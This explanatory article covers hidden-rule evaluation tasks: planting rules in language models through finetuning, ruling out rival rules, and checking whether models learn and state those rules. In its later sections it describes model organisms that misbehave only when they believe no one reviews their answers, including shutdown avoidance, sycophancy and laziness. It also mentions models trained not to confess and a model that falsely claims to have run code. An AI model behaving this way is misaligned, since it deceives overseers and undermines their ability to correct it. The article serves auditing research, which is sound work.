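# Evaluation tasks built on one hidden rule, and how to check that a language model learned it

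## What a hidden-rule task is

A hidden-rule task tests what a language model learns from examples. Its designers choose a rule, generate examples that all follow it, and train a model on them without stating the rule. They then check whether the model's answers follow the rule, and often also ask the model to describe it. Researchers use these tasks to study how models generalise from training data and how far to trust a model's account of its own behaviour.

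In an invented example, a model reads ten facts about a used car (make, year, price, mileage, horsepower, colour, fuel, gearbox, number of doors, interior) and answers yes or no to buying it. The hidden rule is to answer yes exactly when the interior is leather. Every training example follows this rule without stating that the interior matters, so the data looks like car listings, each followed by a buyer's decision. Real tasks can be about this simple. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models on yes-or-no decisions over ten named fields, with car purchases as one of the settings.

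### The vocabulary

A *policy* is a model's mapping from inputs to outputs, however the model computes it. The car model's policy is a function from listings to yes or no (strictly, to a probability of yes, since models usually sample their answers). The *hidden rule* is the function from listings to yes or no that the designers used to write the verdicts. The two can agree on every car even if nothing inside the model resembles the instruction "look at the interior". Zhong and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that their models store the decision trees behind the data. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of models trained on several related tasks and found that training had often done little more than add one fixed direction to the internal activations. For most of the tasks, that direction was nearly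 the same whether the model was processing a training example or a passage about the battle of Trafalgar.

Training starts from a *base model*, which here means the model before training on the task. Many people use the term only for a model with no chat training at all. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) use it in the wider sense in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, where one of the base models is Google's gemma-2-2b-it, which already had chat training.

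*Finetuning* is further training of a model on a chosen set of examples. Supervised finetuning (SFT) pairs a car listing with the right verdict and adjusts the model's weights to make that verdict more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pairs the listing with two verdicts, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the likelihood of the preferred verdict relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own verdict, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring verdicts more likely. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) lists completely new tasks among the things DPO is bad for. DPO may work better for planted rules than this suggests, since Wang, Bau and Wallace used it to retrain 80 of the Pando models with the same base model and decision rules.

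Much of this work freezes the base model's weights and trains a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights. For a weight matrix W of size d × k, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k). The model then uses W + BA in place of W, with BA multiplied by a scaling factor. The rank r is small, at 8 in Pando and 64 in the models that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides as practice targets for auditors. Removing the adapter restores the base model, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after training.

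### Why researchers plant rules

A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour so that they can test methods on it. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. The 2023 essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed studying deception by starting with models that researchers had built to deceive. A model that is very good at deceiving will get past the detectors, so nobody can otherwise count what the detectors missed.

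The same reasoning applies to more ordinary behaviour. Researchers can check a model's report that it chooses cars by mileage if they planted the rule it follows, but they have no such answer key for a deployed model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) finetuned hundreds of models from one base model, each with a known behaviour, and used the model-behaviour pairs as labelled data to train an adapter that makes models describe themselves. One group of 98 models followed simple heuristics, such as always buying the cheapest home.

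Shenoy and colleagues generated the training answers with a model that had the heuristic in its instructions. Such answers often state it outright, so to keep it hidden, they had a second model remove explicit mentions of the heuristic while preserving the choice and the reasoning. Without that step, a finetuned model could have learned only to repeat a sentence stating the heuristic.

Hidden-rule tasks are less realistic than natural settings, as Zhong and colleagues concede. They argue that a method which struggles in an easy, artificial setting is unlikely to solve a hard, natural one. That seems right, but success in the artificial setting is much less reassuring, because a tool that recovers the leather rule may still miss whatever a deployed model has learned.

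### The formal scheme

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave the general form that many of these tasks share. It has three parts:

- a latent state z, drawn from a set Z of possibilities: the information the model has to work out;
- a training generator φ_T, which produces documents that depend on z, so that the training set is D = {d₁, …, dₙ} ~ φ_T(z);
- a test generator φ_E, which produces questions whose right answers also depend on z, so that Q ~ φ_E(z).

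The experimenters finetune the model on D and score it on Q. In one task, z is the real identity of "City 50337", which is Paris. The training documents give its distance from other cities (for instance, 16,900 km from Sydney), and one test question is what country it is in.

In the car example, z is the leather rule and Z is the set of rules the designers might have picked. The generator φ_T(z) draws a random car and attaches the verdict that follows from z. A single document fits many rules, and only the collection narrows them down. For example, a red diesel with leather seats and the verdict "yes" fits "buy red cars" and "buy diesels" as well as it fits the leather rule, and it also fits rules that combine several facts.

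At test time, the prompt contains none of the training documents, so the knowledge has to come from training alone. This is called *out-of-context*. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning isn't in the context window, and contrasts it with in-context reasoning, where the intermediate steps are in the window. Zhong and colleagues also have a practical reason for putting the rule into the weights. If the rule were in the prompt, an auditing method could succeed by reading it there, without recovering anything the model had learned.

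The scheme also requires that the model can do well on Q only if it has learned z, and the designers have to ensure this. A random guess at which of ten facts decides the purchase will be right one time in ten, and a model with ordinary ideas about what car buyers like might do better without any training on the listings. Treutlein and colleagues therefore compare most scores with a baseline. When they ask what function a made-up name stands for, they also measure how often the model gives the same answer for the other names.

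### Why the test questions take a different form

If φ_E just drew more cars from φ_T, it would be an ordinary *held-out test*, which uses examples of the same kind as the training data that the designers kept out of training. Passing it rules out one simple explanation, that the model memorised particular listings.

A held-out test does not rule out every other rule the model might have learned. Leather cars tend to be expensive. Suppose 97 percent of the leather cars in the listings cost over $30,000 and 97 percent of the cloth ones cost less. A policy that uses only price then scores 97 percent on the training cars. It also scores about 97 percent on the held-out cars, because the same generator made both sets with the same correlation. Adding more cars from that generator will not show whether the model learned to use leather or price.

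Wording can mislead in a similar way, because a model may rely on how the listings are phrased. Zhong and colleagues guard against this by training on about 1,000 differently worded templates and testing on a format that never occurred in training. A test can depart further from training by changing what the question asks for. The car model might have to choose between two cars that are identical except for the interior, or say which of the ten facts determines the answer. Learning to continue listings with the right word is not enough to answer either question.

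Wang, Engels and colleagues used three sets of examples for each task: one for training, one of unseen examples in the same form, and one in a different form. In one task, the model learned to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. Its accuracy on unseen examples of the same form was close to 1.0. The different-form questions tested whether the model would report having such a trigger, and it did worse on them than it had before training. The model had not overfitted to the particular training examples, but what it learned did not carry over to the other kind of question.

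A change of form makes failures harder to interpret. Treutlein and colleagues' questions also require skills and knowledge from before finetuning. For example, to name a typical food of City 50337, a model must identify the city and know something about French cooking. Finetuning can damage those other skills. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that the Pando car-purchase models they examined, which had all learned to answer only yes or no, averaged 85.7 percent of their base model's score on a general chat test. So if the car model picks leather in every listing but compares two cars incorrectly, it may lack the rule in any usable form, or it may have become worse at comparing things.

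### Three separate questions

The designers know for certain what rule is behind the data, but not what happened in the model. That involves three questions that people often confuse: whether the model's behaviour changed, whether it learned this rule rather than another that fits the listings, and whether it can state the rule. In the car example, nearly any combination of answers is possible.

| Invented car model | Behaviour changed? | Learned the leather rule? | States the leather rule? |
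|---|---|---|---|
| Decides as it did before training; guesses "leather" when asked | No | No | Yes |
| Says yes to every car; names no reason | Yes | No | No |
| Says yes above $30,000; answers "leather" when asked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says yes to leather; answers "low mileage" when asked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says yes to leather; answers "leather" when asked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To show that training changed a model's behaviour, you need a score for the base model as well as the trained one. In OpenAI's guide, which finetunes a customer-service assistant for friendliness, the untrained model already averages 2.525 out of 4. Similarly, a model that already preferred leather in cars would pass every behavioural test after training, even though the training hadn't taught it that preference. Training a model on a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the model will show it. Some of the models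 that Shenoy and colleagues trained on rare quirks never showed the quirk when tested. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened AuditBench models for how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour relative to the untrained model, and worked with the seven that remained.

A high rate of the expected answer doesn't show which rule the model used. Wang, Bau and Wallace point out that a model may have learned to give that answer unconditionally. The second car model in the table answers yes for all the leather cars, which is a perfect score if the test contains only leather cars. Their remedy is to remove the deciding feature and test again. If the tester swaps leather for cloth and keeps the other nine facts the same, the model that always answers yes will still answer yes, and so will the model that goes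 by price if the car is expensive.

A model can follow the rule without stating it, or state it without following it. Zhong and colleagues taught all their models to decide by the true rule, but deliberately trained some to give that rule as their reason, some to give a false rule that used entirely different fields, and some to give no reason. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, so they measure how strongly a model shows its behaviour separately from how often it admits to it.

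A model can also fail to state the rule for a reason that nobody planned. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) raises the possibility that finetuning GPT-3 on yes-or-no labels merely adds a linear classifier on top of the model's final activations. The model would then sort inputs correctly by a rule it could not put into words. The study neither proved nor ruled out this hypothesis.

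## Building a task that only one rule solves

A model trained on the car listings may follow the leather rule, or it may follow a *rival rule*, a different rule that agrees with the hidden one on all or nearly all of the training examples. A task requires the hidden rule if following it scores higher on the test than following any other rule the model could realistically end up with after this training. In symbols, S(h*) > S(h) for every other rule h in H, where h* is the hidden rule, S(h) is the test score of a policy that follows rule h, and H is the set of rules the model could realistically end up with.

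H is hard to specify because nobody can list all the rules a language model might pick up. The size of the gap in scores also matters. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a small model that reached 89.4 percent accuracy on this task. The same kind of model, trained on the hypotheses alone, still reached 61.6 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for chance. So a model that scores 60 percent may never use the premise, and one that scores 89.4 percent may still ignore it on many items. The paper argues for using 61.6 percent as the baseline. Designers of hidden-rule tasks can do better because they write the data themselves and can remove most of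 the shortcuts.

### Why examples alone don't settle the rule

Suppose each car has ten yes/no fields. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cars and, since a rule assigns yes or no to each of them, 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Each new car in the training set halves the number of rules that fit. After 500 different cars, 2⁵²⁴ rules still fit, and exactly half of them assign yes to any given car outside the training set. Showing all 1,024 cars would leave only one rule, but the number of possible free-text listings is unlimited. The rule "buy leather cars unless the listing mentions a lighthouse" gives the same answers as "buy leather cars" on every training set that doesn't mention a lighthouse, and there are endlessly many rules like it.

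A few examples can be enough if the learner considers only a narrow class of rules, such as conjunctions, which require certain fields to have certain values. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the number of well-chosen examples needed to single out one conjunction as min(r + 2, n + 1), where r is the number of fields the rule uses and n is the total number of fields. For the leather rule, r is 1 and n is 10, so three cars are enough. The first is a leather car labeled yes. The second, also labeled yes, is a leather car that differs from the first in all nine other fields, so none of those fields can be part of the rule. The third is a cloth car labeled no, which eliminates "buy everything".

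If any rule is allowed, though, 2¹⁰²¹ rules still fit those three cars. Designers can't restrict a language model to conjunctions, so they try to eliminate the alternatives it is likely to learn, such as short rules over the visible fields and rules that match what the base model learned in pretraining.

### Counting the survivors

If the ten fields are independent and each is a yes half the time, we can calculate how many wrong single-field rules should survive n random examples. There are 20 single-field rules, because each field can count in either direction ("buy diesels" or "buy anything but diesels"). The leather rule always survives, and the first example eliminates its opposite. Each of the other 18 gives the right verdict on a random car with probability 1/2, so it survives n examples with probability (1/2)ⁿ. The expected number of survivors of these 18 is therefore 18/2ⁿ, which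 is 0.56 after five examples and about 0.018 after ten.

Ten examples are therefore enough if the model can learn only single-field rules, but not if it can combine two fields. "Buy cars that have leather and a diesel engine" agrees with the leather rule on three quarters of all cars, differing only on leather cars without a diesel engine. There are 36 such rules, because leather can be combined with the presence or absence of any of nine other fields, using "and" or "or". Each fits all ten examples with probability 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056, so about two of the 36 will still fit. After 40 examples, the expected number is 0.0004.

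The closer a candidate is to the hidden rule, the longer it lasts:

| Share of cars on which the candidate agrees with the hidden rule | Survives 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 75% | 0.056 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.006 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
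| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | under 0.0001 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More generally, if there are m candidates and each disagrees with the hidden rule on at least a fraction ε of inputs, the expected number of survivors after n examples is at most m(1 − ε)ⁿ. With a million candidates that each disagree on 5 percent of cars, about 360 examples reduce that number to 0.01. Finetuning sets are usually much larger than this, so the number of candidates is rarely the problem. The trouble comes from the rivals in the table's last row, which agree with the hidden rule on every car the generator produces.

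*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AmbiMath, a task deliberately built so that two rules fit the training data. A model reads two numbers and has to produce a third. Every training example has the form (y − 2, y + 2) → y, so both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" give the right answer. The test uses pairs on which the two rules give different answers. For 17 and 5, adding gives 19 and subtracting gives 3. After ordinary finetuning, Llama 3.1 8B added on 65.3 percent of the test items and subtracted on 34.7 percent.

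*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many predictors with similar expected error on the training distribution. Adding a hundred thousand more examples of the same form would leave AmbiMath just as underspecified, but adding a few pairs like 17 and 5 would separate the two rules. Gao and colleagues instead kept the examples and added training terms based on a plain-language statement of which number to use. This raised accuracy on the intended rule to at least 96.3 percent. Designers of a hidden-rule task can't do that without giving away part of the rule, so they have to change the examples.

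### When the model learns an easier rule

In the counting argument, a single wrong answer eliminates a candidate rule for good. Training a neural network instead lowers the average error step by step, and a rule that is wrong on 5 percent of the examples already has a low average error. If that rule is much easier to learn than the true one, the model may learn it first and never switch to the true one.

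Networks do seem to favour easy rules. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image networks on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of the four could predict the label. They then tested the networks on figures where these features no longer varied together. All three kinds of network relied mostly on colour, and two ignored everything else. When colour was unavailable as a cue, the networks relied on size. The researchers' explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a cue with a short description than one with a long description. The two AmbiMath rules are about equally simple, which may be why neither clearly prevailed.

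In those experiments every cue was equally reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network, and found that a network can favor a more available feature over one that predicts the label slightly better.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found something similar in transformers, the architecture behind language models. They computed labels from strings of bits with a known rule, then flipped some input bits at random before training. As a measure of how complicated a rule f is, they used its *sensitivity*:

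I[f] = Σᵢ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped))

A rule's sensitivity is the expected number of single-field flips that would change its verdict. The leather rule has a sensitivity of 1 because only the interior affects the verdict, and changing it always changes the verdict. A rule to buy whenever an odd number of four given fields are yes has a sensitivity of 4.

Across 3,200 random rules that each depended on a few bits, the transformers typically failed to learn the true rule, even though they reached nearly the best possible accuracy on fresh data with the same noise. Peters and colleagues also tested a true rule for which a much less sensitive rule had almost the same accuracy on noisy data. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. They could learn the true rule when the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, but only if the reward had about the right strength. These models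 were trained on bit strings with fairly heavy noise, so the result may not apply to finetuning a chat model. But it does show that a model can learn the wrong rule and still get close to the best possible score on noisy held-out data.

### The Pando recipe

In Zhong and colleagues' generator, each setting has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. For cars, the two-valued fields are brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior and condition. The whole-number fields are year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price, and the generator draws each one uniformly from a range, such as $5,000 to $100,000 for price. This gives about 16 trillion possible cars.

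The hidden rule is a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. To build a tree of depth d, the generator picks d different fields. Every path from the first question to a verdict covers each field once, though the order can differ between branches. A depth-1 tree has one question, such as whether the interior is leather. A depth-4 tree has 15 question points and 16 verdicts. Numerical questions split at the median, so that each divides the cars roughly in half. The generator draws the verdicts at random, requiring that between 40 and 60 percent of all cars get a yes.

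This condition rules out "Buy if it has leather and all-wheel drive" at depth 2, because that rule accepts only a quarter of the cars. With two yes/no fields and four equal groups of cars, two groups must get a yes and two a no, which leaves six possible rules. Four depend on only one field. The other two are exclusive-or rules, such as buying a car that has leather or all-wheel drive but not both. Zhong and colleagues want each depth-d rule to depend on exactly d fields, but a complete tree alone does not guarantee this, so anyone who copies the recipe should reject draws in which a field makes no difference.

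Next, the generator fills in the listings. For each example, it draws a car, one of about 1,000 sentence templates, and one of about 600 lead-ins to the answer, such as "Pull the trigger? (yes/no):". Finetuning uses 100,000 of these examples once each, in batches of 16, for a total of 6,250 weight updates. The target is the verdict, along with a stated reason in two of the three training conditions.

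Zhong and colleagues then test every model on 2,000 held-out cars in a format that never occurred in training. They discard any model that does not exceed 95 percent accuracy and train a new one with a different random seed. Between 88 and 92 percent of the models pass, with slightly fewer passing at depth 4.

A 95 percent threshold rejects a model that gets one whole branch of a depth-4 tree wrong. With even splits, each verdict covers one sixteenth of the cars, or 6.25 percent, so the model scores 93.75 percent. At depth 5, the same mistake would affect about 3 percent of the cars, and the model would pass. The threshold is weaker against small errors in numbers. If the true rule is to buy above $52,500, a model that switches at $57,000 is wrong on fewer than 5 percent of cars and passes. Passing the filter is therefore good evidence about which fields a model uses and rougher evidence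 about the exact cut-offs.

The team trained 20 models for each combination of depth, setting and training condition, drawing a new tree for each model. With four depths, three settings and three conditions, that gives the 720 models. Because each combination was repeated with different trees, no result depends on one unusually easy tree.

### What each design choice is for

A name can reveal the answer before any training. *Connecting the Dots* names its functions with six random letters and its cities with random five-digit numbers, so the base model can't guess the answer from them. Pando keeps ordinary names such as "price" and "condition" to make the interface realistic, but its verdicts are random. A tree is as likely to favour cloth as leather, so ordinary ideas about good cars don't help on average.

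**The hidden rule should be one that the base model would not guess.** A model can name a rule such as "sort the list in ascending order" without learning anything, because it is the first rule most people would try. Drawing the rule at random from a large set makes a correct guess less likely. For example, a rule that uses four fields out of ten has 210 possible choices of fields, compared with 10 for a rule that uses one. Treutlein and colleagues worried that their simple functions were too familiar from pretraining, so they also tried addition and subtraction with random constants of up to 1,000. The models still did well on functions such as x + 883.

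If 95 percent of the verdicts are yes, a model that always answers yes scores 95 percent. Pando's balance condition caps the score for any constant answer at 60 percent. But balance doesn't prevent other shortcuts. The three labels in the natural language inference data were evenly balanced, and the model that never saw a premise still scored 61.6 percent.

**Independent fields.** The counting argument works only if the fields vary independently. In real listings, new cars cost more and powerful ones use more fuel. Sampling from uniform ranges instead produces some implausible cars, such as a nine-seater with 600 horsepower for $5,000, and these cars distinguish a rule about horsepower from a rule about price. When designers can't avoid a correlation, they can include enough exceptions that the rival rule gives the wrong answer on a substantial share of the training examples.

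Sometimes a task has to block an easy route to the right answer. If the training data gave the distance from City 50337 to a suburb of Paris, a single document would nearly identify the city, and the model would not have to combine information from several documents. *Connecting the Dots* therefore uses only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from City 50337. The models' distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average for far cities and were worse for nearer ones, probably because the models had never had to produce such short distances.

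**Varied wording.** Language models learn sentence patterns as well as facts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models that had been through many rounds of training and alignment still associated grammatical templates with particular subject areas. If every description of a leather car included the phrase "inside, you'll find", the model could learn a rival rule based on that phrase, which wouldn't appear in any list of the car's fields. Choosing the template independently of the car removes the link between the phrase and leather.

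**The model shouldn't be able to memorise the content.** The functions in *Connecting the Dots* take the 198 whole numbers from −99 to 98 as inputs, and the training set contained each input and its output about 13 times. A memorised table of 198 entries would match the hidden function on every input in that range, so more questions of the same kind could not distinguish memorising the table from learning the function. Asking for the function's definition or inverse can distinguish them. Memorisation is less of a risk in Pando, because 100,000 cars are a tiny fraction of the 16 trillion possible cars. A task can also put new content in every prompt, such as two freshly generated lookup tables, so that there is no fixed mapping to memorise.

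The city task adds a little noise to the distances in its answers, so that they don't exactly match figures the model may have memorised in pretraining. Noise in the inputs is riskier, because it can change which rule scores best. Say the hidden rule is to buy cars that meet four yes/no conditions, and each of those fields is misreported with probability p. A car that appears to meet all four really does so with probability (1 − p)⁴, which drops below one half once p exceeds about 0.16. Above that point, the most accurate policy is to refuse every car. A model that learned this policy would have fit the training data well without learning the hidden rule.

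### How complex the rule should be

A simple rule is easy to plant but also easy to guess, while a complicated one may be too hard for the model to learn. If the model then fails to state the rule, the failure is hard to interpret because the model may never have learned it. Zhong and colleagues stopped at depth 4 because agents trying to work out the rules from ten examples already got only 57 to 61 percent of the verdicts right at that depth.

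The number of fields is only a rough guide to difficulty. A rule that requires four yes/no conditions to hold at once refuses fifteen cars out of sixteen, so always answering "no" scores 93.75 percent. With the odd-number rule over four fields, any rule that leaves out one of the fields agrees with the full rule on exactly half of the cars, so a high score is strong evidence that the model learned the full rule. But rules like this are hard to learn. In a related problem from Treutlein and colleagues, the model has to work out several hidden bits from whether their sum is odd or even. With up to 32,000 relevant training examples, GPT-3.5 put an average of 80 percent probability on the correct values.

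In their other tasks, difficulty did not always show up in training performance. When two unnamed functions took turns generating the outputs, GPT-3.5 learned the mixture of outputs almost perfectly. It identified the two functions better than the baseline, but still poorly. A designer studying whether models can state their rules may want to include some rules this hard, along with simpler ones that the model can reliably describe. If a model can't describe even "buy if the interior is leather", the rule's complexity is unlikely to be the problem.

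### Realism against exact ground truth

The task is artificial, since people don't choose cars by following a random decision tree. Zhong and colleagues reply that shallow trees resemble checklists, in which a few salient facts settle a decision. They add that because the setting is artificial, they know exactly which fields and thresholds determine each verdict, so they can score a proposed rule field by field. They also argue that methods which fail in an easy setting will probably fail in a hard one.

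One argument for synthetic data is that natural data can contain cues that task designers don't know about. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks classified new photographs of the same kind perfectly, but none of the three cues fully explained this. There was probably a fourth cue that nobody had labelled. With natural data, designers can rule out only the rival rules they think of. When a generator writes every listing from ten fields and a template, they at least have a complete list of what went in.

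The drawback of that list is that Pando's rules use only labelled features. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind a real model's behaviour may be latent, spread across the input or only indirectly expressed. For example, a deployed model might turn down cars whose sellers seem to be in a hurry, which no field in the listing records. Zhong and colleagues suggest rules over latent or compositional features as a next step, but these would bring back some of the uncertainty about rival rules that the labelled fields removed.

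## Keeping the rules in a set of tasks distinct

Researchers need to test more than one planted rule to draw conclusions about models in general or about a method for auditing them. If several tasks in a set share a rule, the set provides less evidence than its size suggests. Two tasks are *distinct* if learning the rule of either one gives a model no advantage on the other.

Tasks that differ in topic or wording don't necessarily have distinct rules. Suppose one task trains a model to pick the cheaper of two cars, and another trains it to pick the cheaper of two loans. The prompts share almost no words, but a model that learned "prefer the cheaper" from the cars will probably do well on the loans without further training. Two tasks can also share all their wording and still be distinct. For example, "buy if the interior is leather" and "buy if the mileage is low" can use the same listings,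 as long as interior and mileage vary independently.

When two rules apply to the same inputs, designers can check for overlap before training by counting how often the rules agree. Unrelated rules that each return yes for half of the inputs agree on about half of them. Drawing rules at random doesn't prevent overlap. Two random depth-4 trees from the generator that Zhong and colleagues used have at least one field in common about 93 percent of the time, since each tree uses four fields from the same set of ten.

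If auditors have to name the rule, the rules should also be easy to tell apart in words. One AuditBench model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, while others flatter users or defer to users who are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing agents mistook the first model's behavior for sycophancy, even when they had summaries that directly described its rising enthusiasm.

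### The cross-task matrix

Counting agreements compares the rules on paper. To see what training does, designers can build a *cross-task matrix*. They finetune a separate copy of the base model on each task, test every copy on every task, and subtract the base model's score:

Δᵢⱼ = S(model trained on task i, tested on task j) − S(base model, tested on task j)

The diagonal cells, where i = j, show whether training worked. A high value off the diagonal suggests that the two tasks share all or part of a rule.

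In this invented example, every test question offers two options, so guessing scores 50 percent. The brackets give the change from the base model.

| | Test: cheaper car | Test: cheaper loan | Test: leather car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58 | 64 | 50 |
| Trained on cheaper car | 97 (+39) | 91 (+27) | 51 (+1) |
| Trained on cheaper loan | 88 (+30) | 98 (+34) | 49 (−1) |
| Trained on leather car | 57 (−1) | 63 (−1) | 96 (+46) |

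Training on cars raises the model's score on loans by 27 points, compared with 34 from training on loans directly, so these three tasks contain about two rules. The base model already scored 64 on loans, so the 63 in the bottom row is not evidence of transfer from leather, though it would look like modest transfer without that baseline. The one-point changes are not meaningful, because with 200 questions per test the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points.

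A large negative cell also indicates a shared rule. If the rule in a fourth task were to pick the more expensive car, the model trained to pick the cheaper car would drop from 42 percent to 3, because it would compare the prices correctly but choose the wrong car. A small drop on every other task is more likely to be general damage from finetuning.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it give harmful answers elsewhere. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), finetuned a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations, and tested it on all 12. The harmful behaviour transferred more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with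 the same topic. It also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring. A designer who counted the combinations as 12 distinct tasks would therefore be counting far too many.

The same researchers trained a small model from scratch on invented sequences. Each task had two possible answers, such as the last item in the sequence or the first. They taught the model to give one answer on every task, then trained it for ten steps to give the other answer on a single task and topic. On that task, the rate of the new answer rose by 84 to 93 percentage points across all five topics, including one that shared almost nothing with the training topic. The rate rose by 28 to 78 points on two related tasks, by 11 to 21 on two others, and by about 0 on the remaining task.

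A cell near zero doesn't prove that two rules differ, though. In a larger version of this setting, Askin and colleagues switched the model's answer on the first-or-last task, and the "majority" task moved by at most 5 points. Yet the two tasks are defined so that they have the same answers on almost every sequence. The majority task asks for the item that fills more than half of the sequence, but the sequences have three to six items with no immediate repeats, so there is almost never such an item. When there isn't one, the answer is the last item before the switch and the first item after it. Each prompt begins with a label for its task, and the model apparently tied what it learned to the label. The matrix therefore measures distinctness for one model after one amount of training (eight steps, in this case), and designers should compare the rules' definitions as well. Similar caution applies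 to evidence from inside a model, such as the near-zero similarity that *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports between the internal directions for two tasks.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

Another way to look for shared rules is to measure how easily a model with one behaviour learns another. Kane and colleagues developed *limited-parameter finetuning* to help auditors find behaviours that a model shows only in situations the auditor hasn't thought of. The auditor collects blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and finetunes the model on them, usually for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters. Every ten steps, another language model rates how strongly the behaviour appears in the finetuned model's answers to held-out prompts.

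If p is too small, the model learns nothing. If p is 1, models with and without the hidden behaviour learn it about equally well. In between, a model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it everywhere faster than one that doesn't. Some behaviours are harder to teach than others, so the researchers normalise the score:

R = e(M_{t,p}, D) / e(M_{t,1}, D)

Here D is the set of examples, M_{t,p} is the model after t steps with a fraction p of its parameters trainable, and e is the judge's score. An R near 1 means limited finetuning brought out the behaviour as fully as ordinary finetuning did. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5 percent of its parameters trainable, its R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

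To test whether the method could pick out a planted behaviour, Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one of these behaviours:

- sycophancy: going along with flawed reasoning;
- risk omission: ignoring a danger that the user has mentioned;
- laziness: stopping partway through a list of items;
- shutdown avoidance: arguing against turning off an AI system;
- impulsivity: recommending a tempting short-term option over a better long-term one.

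Each of the five models misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. The researchers then finetuned each model on each of five datasets, one per behaviour. Each dataset had 450 examples, none with such a system prompt.

When 5 percent of parameters were trainable, each of four models showed its own behaviour almost as fully as after full finetuning, but not the other behaviours. The exception was laziness, which all five models struggled to learn, including the one that already had it. Kane and colleagues suspect the prompt format is the cause, because the laziness prompts contain a list to process, while the others are ordinary prose.

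For the other four behaviours, this is good evidence of distinctness. Sycophancy and impulsivity sound related, and the judge's instructions for impulsivity describe it as a kind of sycophancy, but neither gave a model a comparable head start on the other. The laziness results don't show whether laziness is distinct. If 5 percent of parameters is too few for the laziness model itself, the other models' failure to learn laziness is no evidence that their behaviours are unrelated to it. A larger fraction might have worked better. When the researchers compared each model with a control that lacked its behaviour, the laziness model stood out most at 10 to 50 percent, while most of the others did so at 3 to 10 percent.

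The experiment also tests only half of each hidden rule. Each rule has the form "if nobody reviews the answer, do X", but the finetuning examples omit the system prompt, so the experiment compares only the five versions of X. Because all five models share the "if" part, a model trained on one of these rules might well have an advantage in learning when to apply another.

A head start also doesn't prove that two behaviours are the same. Kane and colleagues applied the method to seven AuditBench models as well, using examples related to each hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For instance, a model trained to be sceptical of specific AI laws learned more readily than the model it was built from to dismiss safety reviews and urge rapid deployment. Kane and colleagues haven't established how similar the examples have to be, or how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

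Another problem with the ratio is that it doesn't subtract the model's starting score, so a model that scores 40 before this finetuning and 80 after full finetuning has an R of 0.5 before it has learned anything. In one experiment, the researchers also report a version that subtracts the starting score, which seems better for checking distinctness.

### Many rules in one model, or one rule per model

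In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on 100 rules. Each rule belonged to a named character who made one kind of choice, so Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes. The character picked the option with the higher weighted sum, using five weights drawn at random from −100 to 100. One finetuning run on 5,000 examples, 50 per character, covered all 100 rules, whereas Pando needed a separate and much larger run for each rule.

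Rules learned by the same model may interfere with one another. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights that the models actually used from 5,000 new choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The remaining error could come from interference or from having only 50 examples of each rule. Training a separate model on each of a few characters, with the same 50 examples, would help distinguish these causes.

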